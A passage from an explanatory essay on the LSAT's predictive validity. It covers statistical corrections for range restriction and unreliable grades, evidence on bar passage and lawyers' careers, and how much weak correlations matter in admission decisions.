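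LSAC's averages also give a rough idea of u. The difference between the raw and corrected correlations implies that the standard deviation of LSAT scores is about 1.4 times as large among applicants as among enrolled students, and that of college grades about 1.3 times as large. (LSAC prints a standard deviation of 5.38 beside the mean LSAT score for 2025, but it can't be used here because it appears to describe how much the schools' averages differ from one another.) With a ratio of 1.4, Thorndike's formula would raise the correlation from 0.42 to only about 0.54. The rest of the rise to 0.60 comes from college grades. Applicants with high LSAT scores also tend to have high college grades, so the LSAT score picks up part of what college grades predict.

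A ratio of 1.4 would put Penn at 24 percent, well below 39 percent. Penn was more selective than the average school, so it may have narrowed the range of scores more, but 39 percent still looks optimistic.

Correcting the correlations also changes two conclusions drawn from the raw figures. Between the 2010 and 2025 studies, the raw correlation for the LSAT rose from 0.36 to 0.42, but the corrected one rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, so most of the apparent improvement seems to reflect changes in who enrolled. In the raw data for 2025, a candidate's average score has a higher correlation than the highest score (0.42 against 0.38), but the difference almost disappears after correction (0.60 against 0.59). Schools probably pay more attention to the highest score when they choose students, which restricts its range more.

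### What the correction depends on

Both formulas take the line relating LSAT scores to grades among students and extend it to applicants who have no law school grades. The result is accurate only if the line has the same slope among rejected applicants. Suppose the line at Penn was flatter at lower scores, so that the slope across the whole pool was only three-quarters of the slope among students. If applicants' scores were spread twice as widely as students', the corrected figure would then be 27 percent of the variance instead of 39. If the line was steeper at lower scores, 39 percent would be too low.

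The relation in AccessLex's simulation seems to depart from a straight line in this second way. The fitted line becomes much flatter once the school applies its cutoff, which would not happen if the relation were straight throughout. The simulated grades stop at 4.00, which may hold down the grades of the highest scorers. A correction based on the flatter line would fall short of 0.45.

The correction also assumes that actual grades scatter around the line equally at every score. If the typical distance from the line were 20 percent larger across Penn's applicant pool than among its students, the corrected figure would be 31 percent. If it were smaller, the figure would be above 39 percent. We can't tell from enrolled students' grades how large that distance would be for rejected applicants.

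The lowest scorers a school admits are unusual because, as Stilwell and colleagues point out, the school usually has other evidence that they will do well. In their dispute with Sander, Lempert and colleagues similarly accepted that, among students with the same LSAT score and college grades, those at more selective schools are more likely to have strengths that neither number records, such as better letters of recommendation or a harder college major. Low scorers admitted for such strengths do better than rejected applicants with the same scores would have done. As a result, law school grades rise less steeply with LSAT scores among enrolled students, and even the corrected correlation comes out too low.

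The third condition, that the researcher knows the selection rule and has data on everything in it, is not met here. Thorndike's formula is exact only if the school considered only the LSAT. But according to Guinier and colleagues, Penn used an index that combined an applicant's LSAT score, the typical LSAT score at the applicant's college, and the applicant's class rank there. Among the students who enrolled, differences in class rank moved the index about as much as differences in LSAT scores did. LSAC's formulas account for selection on LSAT scores and college grades together, but not for letters, essays or interviews, or for admitted applicants who choose to go elsewhere.

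The corrected figure makes most sense as an estimate of how well applicants would have performed against a fixed standard, which no school will observe. Penn graded first-year students on a curve, so it would not have given many more low grades even if it had admitted applicants at random.

### Unreliable grades

Correlations are also low because grades measure students' performance imperfectly. A harsh examiner or a lucky question can change a grade, and no test taken a year earlier can predict that. This lowers the correlation even if the test predicts underlying performance well.

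Grades, like LSAT scores, have a reliability coefficient, which is roughly the correlation we would expect between students' averages and their averages on a second, equivalent set of exams. The correction for attenuation, as testing specialists call it, is

r_t = r / √(reliability of the grades).

If we assume that first-year averages at Penn have a reliability of 0.80, correcting for this raises the correlation from 0.37 to 0.41 and the explained variance from 14 to 17.5 percent. We could also divide by the square root of the LSAT's reliability to estimate how closely the underlying abilities are related. That would be a mistake when judging the test as an admission tool, because a school has to use applicants' actual scores, which include measurement error.

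Averaging over more work makes a criterion more reliable. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, give the example of supermarket cashiers, whose speed in one week had a correlation of 0.80 with their speed in another. An average over four weeks had a reliability of 0.95. Supervisors' ratings of job performance are much less reliable, at about 0.46 for managers and 0.61 for other staff. A first-year grade average covers several courses and is probably more reliable than one supervisor's rating, but how much more would have to be measured. A lower reliability produces a larger correction, so a cautious researcher with two equally credible reliability estimates should use the higher one.

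When researchers make both corrections, Sackett and colleagues advise correcting for reliability first, because the reliability estimate usually comes from the selected group. For Penn, assuming a reliability of 0.80 raises the explained variance from 14 to 17.5 percent, and then assuming a spread ratio of 2 raises it to 46 percent, more than three times the original figure.

The two effects, together with chance, also explain much of the variation in the LSAT's correlation from school to school. Stilwell and colleagues found that differences in the spread of students' LSAT scores accounted for 35 or 36 percent of this variation. Linn, Harnisch and Dunbar (1981), in *Validity Generalization and Situational Specificity*, examined 726 LSAT studies and attributed up to 70 percent of the variation to the spread of scores, sampling error and the reliability of grades. The school and year explained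 some of the rest, so the test probably does predict grades better at some schools than at others.

### The case against correcting too much

A dispute about employment tests shows how far a correction can go wrong. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of research on hiring methods that put the corrected correlation between tests of general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51. The paper has more than 6,500 citations. Sackett and colleagues reexamined the evidence in 2022 and estimated the correlation at 0.31, which reduced the explained variance from 26 to about 10 percent.

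They objected to researchers using the formulas on the wrong studies, not to the formulas themselves. In a predictive study, applicants take a test, the employer hires some of them, and researchers later measure how well those people do the job. In a concurrent study, researchers test people who already work there, and the employer almost never used that test to hire them. About 80 percent of the studies were concurrent. But calculating u requires data on applicants, which concurrent studies lack, so the known values came mostly from predictive studies, where the restriction can be severe. Researchers had averaged those values and applied the average to all the studies.

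Suppose a firm hires staff by interview, and the interview has little to do with what a test measures. The staff's test scores then vary almost as much as the applicants' did, so if the test has a correlation of 0.25 with performance among the staff, that figure is about right for the applicants too. Correcting it with a ratio of 1.5 borrowed from other studies would wrongly raise it to 0.36.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* that restriction of range can matter in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agreed that it can, if the employer's original selection method correlated above 0.70 with the new test and the employer hired no more than about one applicant in ten. They thought it implausible that the average study met both conditions. That seems reasonable, but making no correction means assuming that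 u is exactly 1, which will usually make the estimated correlation somewhat too low. Sackett and colleagues accept this, and advise researchers without a credible value for u to report the raw correlation and add that it is probably an underestimate.

On balance, the argument supports LSAC's correction. LSAC's studies are predictive, the schools used the LSAT to choose their students, and LSAC has data on each school's own applicants. Sackett and colleagues also point out that if an employer adds two unrelated scores with equal weight, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the total, which is high enough for range restriction to matter. Law schools use the LSAT in a broadly similar way. The lower figure for job performance doesn't apply to law school, because cognitive tests have long predicted success in education and training better than success at work. However, Sackett and colleagues note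 that nobody had yet re-examined the corrections in research on training.

Their advice does count against the 39 percent figure for Penn. Without the spread of scores among Penn's own applicants, that figure only illustrates the formula and is not an estimate. Using the spread of scores among everyone who took the LSAT would not solve the problem, because people choose where to apply partly by their scores, so the scores of one school's applicants vary less than those of all test-takers. The evidence supports 14 percent among Penn's students and a larger but unknown share among its applicants.

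### Which figure answers which question

Lempert and colleagues were right to use an uncorrected figure, because they were arguing with Sander about the grades that enrolled students had actually received. People who never attended these schools contributed nothing to the differences in grades there, so a correlation that includes them would overstate how much of those differences LSAT scores and college grades account for. The raw 0.42 is also the right figure for a dean who wants to know why some current students are struggling. Correcting for unreliable grades would be wrong for that purpose too, because students' class ranks depend on the grades they got, including the effects of chance.

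Guinier was arguing about admission, where the raw figure understates how well the LSAT predicts law school grades. For a school deciding how much weight to give the test across its whole applicant pool, the relevant figure is the corrected correlation, which averaged 0.60, or 36 percent of the variance. But many of those applicants are easy to admit or reject. The borderline applicants have scores that lie close together, so the LSAT predicts differences in their grades about as poorly as it does among enrolled students, or worse.

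A researcher who wants to know how closely LSAT scores track students' underlying performance in law school could use a correlation that is also corrected for unreliable grades. An applicant who wants to know what grades to expect needs the prediction equation and its typical error rather than any of these correlations. If the relationship between scores and grades is linear and the scatter around the line is equally wide at every score, the equation and its typical error are the same among applicants as among admitted students.

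## What grades leave out: bar examinations and legal work

All the correlations so far, raw or corrected, are with law school grades, but clients care about how well lawyers do their work. If grades capture only part of legal competence, a test could predict grades well and still be a poor guide to who will be a good lawyer. Psychologists call this the criterion problem.

Even a good correlation with grades leaves the question open. Suppose LSAT scores have a correlation of 0.42 with grades, and grades have a correlation of 0.30 with competence. If the LSAT is related to competence only through grades, we multiply the two figures and get 0.13, which is less than 2 percent of the variance. But the LSAT might be related to competence in other ways too, and the two known correlations, r₁ and r₂, only confine the third to the range

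r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

Here the range runs from −0.74 to 0.99, so somebody has to follow students out of law school and find out.

### Passing the bar examination

The bar examination is the licensing test that law graduates take in the state where they want to practise. Of the later outcomes, it is the most similar to the LSAT because it is also a timed written test. *Predicting Bar Success* (2024), a study by Scott, Pals and Wilson for the research organisation AccessLex, covers nearly 20,000 graduates of 39 law schools. It uses mediation analysis to estimate how much of the LSAT's relation to passing at the first attempt is accounted for by first-year grades.

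In the study, first-year law school grades accounted for 73 percent of the relation between LSAT scores and bar passage, and for 81 percent of the relation between college grades and bar passage. For example, if ten more LSAT points raise the prediction of passing by 10 units overall, they raise it by only 2.7 units among students with the same first-year grades. These percentages don't measure how well either credential predicts who will pass, because each is a share of a relation that may be strong or weak.

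On a poster of the results, Scott, Pals and Wilson (2024) write that the LSAT and college grades "directly predict very little in the way of bar passage". "Directly" leaves out the part of the relation that runs through law school grades. An admissions office doesn't have those grades yet, so it needs to know the LSAT's whole relation to bar passage. The researchers also conclude in the full report that predicting bar results from the LSAT and college grades underrates what law schools do to prepare their students. They may be right, but the 73 percent would look the same if teaching made no difference. First-year exams and bar exams might both measure the abilities that the LSAT measures, and a year of exams might measure them better than one morning's test.

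In *Measuring Law Student Success from Admissions Through Bar Passage*, Curcio, Jiang and colleagues (2019) report explained variance figures from a study of 2,440 students who entered law school at Georgia State University or the City University of New York (CUNY) between 2009 and 2015. "Doctrinal" courses each cover a field of law, such as contracts or torts, and usually end in a timed exam.

| Predictors of passing at the first attempt | CUNY | Georgia State |
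|---|---|---|
| LSAT score | 13% | 11% |
| First-year average | 25% | 23% |
| LSAT score and first-year average | model fitted poorly | 29% |
| Grades in first-year and later doctrinal courses | 29% | 28% |
| LSAT score and doctrinal grades | 31% | 30% |

These percentages are not quite the R² of earlier sections. Passing is a yes-or-no outcome, so the researchers used a model that gives each student a probability of passing. They then calculated a substitute known as Nagelkerke's R²:

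R² = (1 − (L₀ ÷ L₁)^(2/n)) ÷ (1 − L₀^(2/n)).

L₁ is the probability that the model assigns to the actual results, L₀ is the probability of those results when every student is given the average chance of passing, and n is the number of students. The scale runs from 0 to 1 as usual, but Curcio and colleagues advise "great caution" in reading it.

They conclude that the LSAT adds little once a school knows its students' grades. That holds for doctrinal grades over several years, where the gain is two percentage points, but less so for the first-year average at Georgia State, where adding the LSAT raises the figure from 23 to 29 percent. The Georgia State results also let us check the 73 percent. In the model with both predictors, one standard deviation on the LSAT (3.73 points) directly adds 0.63 to the logarithm of the odds of passing. The LSAT's correlation with first-year grades was 0.22,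 so a student who scores one standard deviation higher can also expect grades 0.22 standard deviations higher, which add another 0.28. The part that runs through grades is therefore 0.28 out of 0.91, or about 30 percent. This share is small because the LSAT predicts grades only weakly at Georgia State, and an average over 39 schools can hide such cases.

LSAT scores at both schools fell in a narrow range, and the results might differ at a school with a wider one, according to the paper. The data also leave out students who failed out of law school, since they never took the bar exam.

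Missing people matter even more in the largest follow-up, which LSAC commissioned because of rumours that so few students of color passed the bar that law school was not worth their money. Wightman and Ramsey (1998) note in *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study* that no reliable national figures existed to confirm or refute this. The study followed 27,478 people who started law school in 1991, over 70 percent of that year's entrants, through up to five attempts at the exam. Clydesdale (2004), who reanalysed the data in *A Forked River Runs Through Law School*, reports that 94.8 percent eventually passed.

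When nearly everyone passes, no test can have a high ordinary correlation with passing. Suppose scores followed a bell curve, and everyone above a certain score passed while everyone below it failed. The score would predict every result perfectly, but if 94.8 percent passed, its correlation with passing would be only 0.48, so it would explain only 23 percent of the variance. Nagelkerke's measure corrects for this kind of ceiling.

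The reported pass rate is probably too high. Fourteen states and other jurisdictions would not supply their results, so the researchers relied there on law schools and on published lists, which name only the people who passed. They found no result for about 7 percent of graduates. If none of those people passed, the true rate would be about 88 percent. Counting dropouts lowers the rate more. Among Black students who sat the exam, 78 percent eventually passed, but only 57 of every 100 who started law school both graduated and passed. For white students the figures were 97 percent and 83 of every 100. A study that includes only people who sat the bar exam therefore leaves out many of the students for whom a prediction would have mattered most.

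The organisations behind the two exams disagree about whether law schools should use LSAT scores to identify students at risk of failing the bar. The National Conference of Bar Examiners recommends it, according to Curcio and colleagues, but LSAC has told schools not to, FindLaw reported. Yet LSAC also cites outside research to show that the LSAT predicts bar results better than anything else a school knows before students arrive. The two-school study is consistent with that comparison, since college grades did not significantly predict passing at either school. Even if the LSAT is the best predictor available, it can still leave nearly 90 percent of the variance in bar results unexplained.

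### Ratings of lawyers at work

Passing the bar doesn't show how good a lawyer someone is. No public record does, so Marjorie Shultz, a law professor at Berkeley, and Sheldon Zedeck, a psychologist there, had to create a measure. LSAC paid for much of the work. *Identification, Development and Validation of Predictors for Successful Lawyering* (Shultz and Zedeck, 2009) describes how they interviewed lawyers, judges, clients, teachers and students about what makes a lawyer effective. They drew up a list of 26 factors, which includes analysis and reasoning but also negotiation, listening, stress management and community service. They also collected about 715 examples of good and bad conduct, and more than 2,000 Berkeley graduates rated how effective each one was. Someone judging a lawyer could then compare the lawyer's behaviour with these rated examples instead of just choosing a number from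 1 to 5.

About 1,100 volunteers, two-thirds of them from Berkeley and the rest from Hastings College of the Law, took two hours of new tests online. They let the researchers see their LSAT scores and grades, rated their own work, and named two colleagues and two supervisors to rate it too. This produced more than 4,000 appraisals.

In this group the LSAT had a correlation of 0.42 with first-year grades, about the same as in LSAC's national studies. Shultz and Zedeck report in *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness* that it predicted only eight of the 26 factors. The highest of those correlations was 0.15, or 2 percent of the variance, and two were negative. Some of the new tests did better. A questionnaire about the person's past, including how often they had attended workshops to become a better student, had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings across all 26 factors. It thus explained 14 percent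 of the variance in lawyers' ratings, the same share that the LSAT explained of first-year grades at Penn. A situational judgment test, in which people say what they would do about a problem at work or in a team, had a correlation of 0.25. Neither test predicted law school grades better than the LSAT did.

The few skills the LSAT did predict were the ones you would expect. In *Do high LSAT scores and high college grades help – or hurt – lawyers?* (2011), the law professor Stephen Ellmann went through the tables and noted that lawyers with higher scores got better ratings for analysis and reasoning, legal research and writing, but worse ratings for networking and community service.

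The comparison put the LSAT at a disadvantage, however. The volunteers had taken it before law school, in some cases more than 30 years before their colleagues rated them, but they took the new tests at about the time of the ratings. Law schools had also selected them partly on LSAT scores and not at all on the new tests, so only the LSAT scores were restricted in range. Ratings of job performance are unreliable too, which lowers their correlations with any test. If we assume a reliability of 0.5 for the ratings and a spread among applicants 1.4 times that among graduates, the LSAT's correlation with the factor it predicted best, out of 26, rises from 0.15 to 0.29, or about 8 percent of the variance. But restriction of range can't be the main reason for the low correlations, because the same people's scores, with the same narrow spread, predicted their first-year grades as well as usual.

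The ratings raise more doubts about the new tests than about the LSAT. Lawyers chose their own raters, and lawyers on bad terms with a supervisor may not have volunteered. People also tend to give colleagues they like high ratings on everything. The questionnaire had similar correlations with 24 of the 26 factors, from stress management to legal research, as we would expect if it partly predicted how well liked a lawyer was. The results also depended on who did the rating. Ellmann points out that lawyers with higher LSAT scores rated themselves lower on integrity, while their peers rated them higher.

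Ellmann also describes a separate sample of current Berkeley students, in which the new tests did less well. When the researchers put all the predictors into one equation for those students, the LSAT predicted their effectiveness most clearly. Shultz and Zedeck, in *Better Predictors of Effective Lawyering*, call the research exploratory and propose using the new tests alongside the LSAT and college grades. There is fairly strong evidence that the LSAT predicts little about most of a lawyer's work, but much weaker evidence that a questionnaire would do better in a real admission round, because applicants, unlike volunteers, would have a strong incentive to say that they attended workshops "very often".

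### Income, satisfaction and service

Lempert, Chambers and Adams (2000) studied law graduates' careers in *Michigan's Minority Graduates in Practice*. In 1997 and 1998 they sent a questionnaire to 2,144 University of Michigan Law School graduates from the classes of 1970 to 1996. The recipients were all the Black, Latino and Native American graduates they could identify and a sample of white graduates. The researchers compared the replies with an index that weighted each graduate's LSAT rank and college grade rank equally.

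The table shows correlations for all respondents. Income is on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from $50,000 to $100,000 counts the same as one from $100,000 to $200,000. The service index awards points for unpaid legal work, mentoring, seats on nonprofit boards and involvement in community organisations. The researchers admit that its weights are arbitrary.

| Graduated | Index and law school grades | Index and income | Index and career satisfaction | Index and service | Law school grades and income |
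|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–79 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.22 |
| 1980–89 | 0.66 | 0.08 | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1990–96 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.22 | 0.14 |

The index predicted final law school grades well but barely predicted income. In a regression that also included years since graduation, sex, age and minority status, the index added 0.2 percent to the explained variance in income. Law school grades added 4.8 percent, and job sector added 7.9 percent.

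Lempert and colleagues found this puzzling, and the arithmetic from the start of this section shows why. If the index were related to income only through law school grades, its correlation with income would be 0.63 × 0.22, or 0.14, for the 1970s graduates, 0.13 for the 1980s and 0.09 for the 1990s. The actual correlations are lower in every decade. Chance could account for any one of these gaps, since each sample had only a few hundred people. But selection would produce the same pattern. Michigan had at least ten applicants for every place, and whatever got people with weaker numbers admitted may also have helped them at work.

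The negative correlations between scores and service come largely from combining minority and white graduates. Minority graduates entered with lower scores on average and later did more service. The correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.01 among minority graduates alone, and from −0.17 to −0.02 among white graduates. The researchers also suggest that Michigan admitted some applicants with lower scores because they seemed committed to serving others. If so, the correlation reflects the school's choices and might disappear among applicants in general.

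Combining the groups also raises the index's correlation with law school grades, which was only 0.22 to 0.35 among white graduates. But it doesn't make the index a useful predictor of income. The correlation between the index and income was between −0.05 and 0.03 within each group in every decade.

Only 51 percent of the minority graduates and 62 percent of the white graduates replied to the survey. Unsuccessful people may have been less willing to reply, in which case the survey could have missed a real relation between scores and failure. The researchers had everyone's law school records, however, and minority graduates who didn't reply had grades only 0.08 lower than those who did, on a scale from 2.0 to 4.5. The gap for white graduates was 0.12. Public directories also listed many graduates who hadn't replied in good jobs. Of 174 minority graduates working in firms with more than 50 lawyers,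 41 percent had not replied, compared with 49 percent of all minority graduates. Successful people were therefore a little more likely to reply, but probably not by enough to hide a strong relation.

The study's larger limits are its outcome measures and its reliance on one school. Income depends as much on the kind of law people choose as on how well they practise it, and a public defender may be a better lawyer than a partner who earns five times as much. Almost all Michigan graduates did well by national standards. Lempert and colleagues expect similar results at perhaps 10 to 15 other elite schools and are less confident about the rest. At a school where many graduates fail the bar, LSAT scores might well predict who has a legal career at all.

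### LSAC's defence

LSAC judges the LSAT by first-year grades and has never offered it as a forecast of careers. It advises schools to weigh other evidence when they choose students. It also argues, based on surveys, that the LSAT samples skills that lawyers use.

Shultz and Zedeck's results support the second argument to some extent, since the LSAT predicted ratings for analysis, research and writing. But a survey showing that lawyers need to reason well doesn't show that the better reasoners among them do better work. Perhaps nearly everyone who gets through a selective law school reasons well enough, and differences in the quality of their work come from something else. The first argument fairly answers the charge that LSAC oversells its test, but it doesn't help a law school that wants to select good lawyers. Michigan's admission policy, for instance, looked for future "esteemed practitioners"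 and "leaders of the American bar". Neither the LSAT nor college grades predicted any of the career outcomes that Lempert and colleagues could measure.

### Maximum and typical performance

Part of the reason may be that the LSAT measures what people can do for a few hours when they know the result matters. Industrial psychologists call this maximum performance. Typical performance is what people do from day to day, when nobody is timing them and they decide how hard to work. A supermarket manager can measure a cashier's maximum speed by asking them to scan a full trolley as fast as possible, and their typical speed from the till's records for an ordinary month. An AI benchmark score is also a maximum if the developer picked the settings that suit the model best, while users get its typical performance.

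Suppose typical performance is the sum of ability and work habits, which are uncorrelated, and a test has a correlation of 0.60 with ability and none with habits. The more habits vary, the less the test correlates with typical performance, even though it measures ability equally well. If habits vary as much as ability does, the correlation is 0.60 ÷ √2, or 0.42. If the standard deviation of habits is twice that of ability, the correlation is 0.60 ÷ √5, or 0.27.

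The timed exams in doctrinal courses resemble the LSAT in this respect, and they may reward the same quickness. Henderson points out in *The LSAT, Law School Exams, and Meritocracy* that testing specialists regard test-taking speed and reasoning as separate abilities with little or no correlation. If both the LSAT and the exams reward speed, the LSAT will predict exam grades better than it predicts performance on work with a longer deadline.

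Curcio and colleagues' data allow a rough test of this. Besides doctrinal courses, the two schools they studied taught "experiential" ones, in which first-year students practise lawyers' tasks. Teachers usually grade such courses on a series of untimed assignments, such as drafting documents or interviewing clients.

| Correlation with first-year grades in | LSAT, CUNY | LSAT, Georgia State | College grades, CUNY | College grades, Georgia State |
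|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal courses | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Experiential courses | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The LSAT's correlation with law school grades falls by about half or more when the work is untimed, while the correlation for college grades barely changes. College grades reflect several years of ordinary work, so they depend more on habits than a single test does. Among the lawyers Shultz and Zedeck studied, college grades were likewise related to ratings for diligence and self-management, but LSAT scores were not. Experiential courses also teach different skills from doctrinal ones, so untimed conditions may explain only part of the fall in the LSAT's correlation. Grades in experiential courses did not predict who passed the bar at either school. This could mean that the bar exam misses some of what lawyers do, or that grades for clinics and drafting exercises are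 too imprecise to predict much.

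## What a weak correlation is worth in a decision

A law school has to choose its students somehow, even if the LSAT predicts their grades only modestly and most of their later work hardly at all. Whether Penn's correlation of 0.37 is good enough depends on who is using it, and the answer would be different for someone betting on which of two students will get better grades, a school admitting a class, and an applicant wondering about their own grades.

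### A pair of students, a class and a single grade

The 62 percent chance that the higher scorer of two random Penn students also gets the higher grade comes from a formula for bell-shaped scores and grades:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

*Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations* (Dunlap, 1994) proposed this way of explaining correlations to people who know no statistics. Each possible pair of students can be plotted as a point, with the difference in their scores on the horizontal axis and the difference in their grades on the vertical axis. In the upper right and lower left quarters, the student with the higher score also has the higher grades. With no correlation, the cloud of points is round and those two quarters hold half of it. A positive correlation stretches the cloud along the rising diagonal. Squeezing it back into a circle tilts the axes and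 widens each of the two quarters from 90 degrees to 90 plus arcsin(r) degrees. For a correlation of 0.37, each becomes 111.7 degrees wide. Together they cover 62 percent of the circle, so the higher scorer has the higher grades in 62 percent of pairs.

Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, applies the formula to Karl Pearson's data on the heights of fathers and sons, which had a correlation of 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, the chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son is 63 percent.

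The 62 percent is an average over all pairs of students, whether their LSAT scores are close or far apart. With the same correlation, the student with the higher score gets better grades 71 percent of the time when the scores are two standard deviations apart, but only 56 percent of the time when they are half a standard deviation apart.

A school admits many students at once, and the test predicts a group's average grade more reliably than one student's grade. In standard units, each student's grade is the correlation r times the test score, plus an error that averages zero at every score. The expected average grade of any group chosen on the test is therefore r times its average score. For 200 students who all scored one standard deviation above the mean, the expected average grade is 0.37 standard deviations above the mean. Chance would typically move that average by only about 0.07 standard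 deviations, so the school can be nearly certain that the group will do better than average, although about one in three of those students would finish below average.

For a single applicant, the range that covers 95 percent of likely grades at Penn shrinks only from 1.00 to 0.93 on either side of the prediction.

| Correlation | Higher scorer gets the higher grade | Share of a perfect test's gain | Explained variance | Reduction in typical error |
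|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 56% | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.37 | 62% | 37% | 14% | 7% |
| 0.60 | 70% | 60% | 36% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 86% | 90% | 81% | 56% |

The third column follows from the argument about groups. If a school admits the top tenth of its applicants by test score, their average score is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.37, their expected grades are 0.65 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect test would rank applicants exactly by their future grades, so the top tenth would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in grades. The real test gives 0.65 ÷ 1.75, or 37 percent, of the perfect test's gain, and this percentage is the same for any cutoff.

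Hubert Brogden proved this in 1946, according to *The Application of Decision Theory and Scaling Methods to Selection Test Evaluation* (Curtis, 1967), a report for the US Navy. The gain grows in proportion to r because prediction errors cancel out in a group average. Explained variance squares the errors first, so they don't cancel. Doubling the correlation doubles what the school gains but quadruples R². The measure in the last column distorts the comparison even more. Curtis points out that it makes raising a correlation from 0.90 to 0.95 look about 30 times as valuable as raising it from 0.05 to 0.10, although the two improvements are worth the same for selection.

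The result holds only if the relation is a straight line and scores and outcomes have distributions of similar shape, as Brogden (1949) restates in *A new coefficient*. If a few outcomes were extremely good or bad while test scores followed a bell curve, a perfect test's gain would no longer be 1.75 standard deviations, and multiplying that gain by r would no longer give the actual test's gain. The correlation must also come from the people the school is choosing among, so for a whole applicant pool the row for 0.60, LSAC's average corrected correlation, is probably more accurate than the row for Penn's 0.37.

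### Selectivity, base rates and costs

Brogden's share doesn't measure the size of the perfect test's gain. Taylor and Russell published tables in 1939 that help with this. They divided people into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and calculated what share of those selected would be satisfactory for a given correlation, selection ratio (the share of applicants accepted) and base rate (the share who would be satisfactory if applicants were chosen at random). Curtis reproduces two of the tables. The figures here are for a correlation of 0.35, the closest to Penn's, and a base rate of 50 percent.

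| Share of applicants accepted | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory among those accepted | 78% | 74% | 70% | 61% | 55% | 51% |

A school using a test that explains 12 percent of the variance gains 28 percentage points if it admits one applicant in twenty, but only one point if it admits nearly everyone. Even a perfect test would gain the less selective school only three points.

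The test's benefit also depends on the base rate, which is the share of students who would be satisfactory if the school admitted without the test. If the school accepts half its applicants, using the test raises the satisfactory share from 50 to 61 percent when the base rate is 50 percent, but only from 95 to 98 percent when it is 95 percent. Eventual bar passage is close to the second case, since 94.8 percent of those who sat the exam in the national study eventually passed. Although a three-point gain barely changes the success rate, it greatly reduces failures, from 5 in 100 to about 2.

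The loss from admitting unsatisfactory students can reverse the decision. Suppose a school gains one unit from each satisfactory student and loses three from each unsatisfactory one, half of all applicants would be satisfactory, and the correlation is 0.35. If the school admits the top half of applicants by test score, 61 percent of those admitted will be satisfactory, and it will lose 0.56 units per student admitted (0.61 − 3 × 0.39). If it admits only the top 5 percent, it will gain 0.12 units per student admitted.

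Curtis tried to put real values on such outcomes for tests the Navy used to pick students for its technical schools. Weighing the consequences of right and wrong decisions made the tests look much more valuable than their correlations did. The general point doesn't depend on this result, which partly assumes that the Navy was using its tests well, because the method set the values by treating the Navy's existing cutoffs as the best possible.

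### Whether explained variance makes effects look too small

The psychologist Robert Abelson used to dismiss factors that explained little variance, until he calculated how much of the variance in a single baseball at bat is due to differences in skill among major league players (*A Variance Explanation Paradox*, 1985). The players' long-run success rates average about 0.270, with a standard deviation of about 0.025, so the variance due to skill is 0.025², or 0.000625. An at bat either produces a hit or doesn't, so the variance of a single result is about 0.27 × 0.73, or 0.197, and skill explains about 0.3 percent of it. When Abelson asked psychologists and graduate students at Yale to estimate this percentage, the median of 61 answers was 25 percent.

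Skill matters in baseball because players bat hundreds of times. Over 550 turns at bat, the chance part of the variance in players' success rates shrinks by a factor of 550, and skill then explains about 64 percent of the variance. Abelson concluded that small shares of variance can matter when effects accumulate. James Hanley, an epidemiologist at McGill University, argued instead in an unpublished reply, *At Variance* (1986), that nobody should try to explain a single turn at bat and that researchers should add up the results before they look for causes.

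Hanley's version shows why the baseball comparison does little to defend the LSAT. A first-year average already combines a year's work, so correcting Penn's figure for unreliable grades raised it only slightly. Most of the variation in grades that the LSAT doesn't explain is not the kind of noise that averages out over a baseball season.

A more direct objection is that squaring a correlation distorts comparisons. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, borrow an example in which someone tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The nickel's correlation with the payoff is 0.447 and the dime's is 0.894, twice as large, just as a dime is worth twice as much as a nickel. Squaring the correlations gives 20 and 80 percent, as if a dime were worth four nickels. Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still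 valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, apply the objection to hiring, where a test's economic value is proportional to r if the test costs nothing. The objection is right for comparing two admission tests, but R² is still the right measure for dividing up the variation in students' grades.

In *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) still square the correlation, but they compare the result with the variance a test could explain instead of the total variance. They estimate that only about a quarter of the variance in job ratings comes from the person rated, with much of the rest due to the raters. A test that explains 10 percent of the total therefore explains 40 percent of what any test could. Oh and Le reply that this is the ordinary correction for unreliable ratings under another name, and that a test with a correlation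 of 0.60 would explain an impossible 144 percent. They are right that it is the same correction. The 144 percent shows only that the estimate of a quarter can't be right where a correlation of 0.60 occurs, and other researchers estimate the reliability of ratings at 0.5 to 0.6.

People who dislike R² can also oversell weak effects. Funder and Ozer recommend a display that turns a correlation into success rates for two equal groups, adding half of r to 50 percent for the higher group. For a correlation of 0.37, that gives 68.5 percent. This is too high when students are split into upper and lower halves on both a test and grades. The true figure is then 62 percent, the same as for the pairs. Funder and Ozer say in a footnote that adding a third of r comes closer in such cases.

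Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, object to assuming that small effects add up. Responses to a repeated stimulus may fade, for instance, so researchers who claim that an effect accumulates should provide evidence or at least a testable argument. They also reject a common example of an important small effect, the correlation of 0.03 between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack. That correlation is tiny largely because most people in the sample would never have had a heart attack anyway, just as a bulletproof vest hardly affects the death rate of people nobody shoots at. The aspirin example therefore doesn't show that a correlation of 0.03 in a psychology experiment reflects a similarly important effect.

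The LSAT's benefit adds up across the students in a class, because the school's average is the average of their grades. The survey of Michigan graduates does not support the empirical claim that a small advantage in first-year grades also builds up over a career, because it found almost no correlation between admission credentials and income.

### Choosing a candidate and bounding its failures

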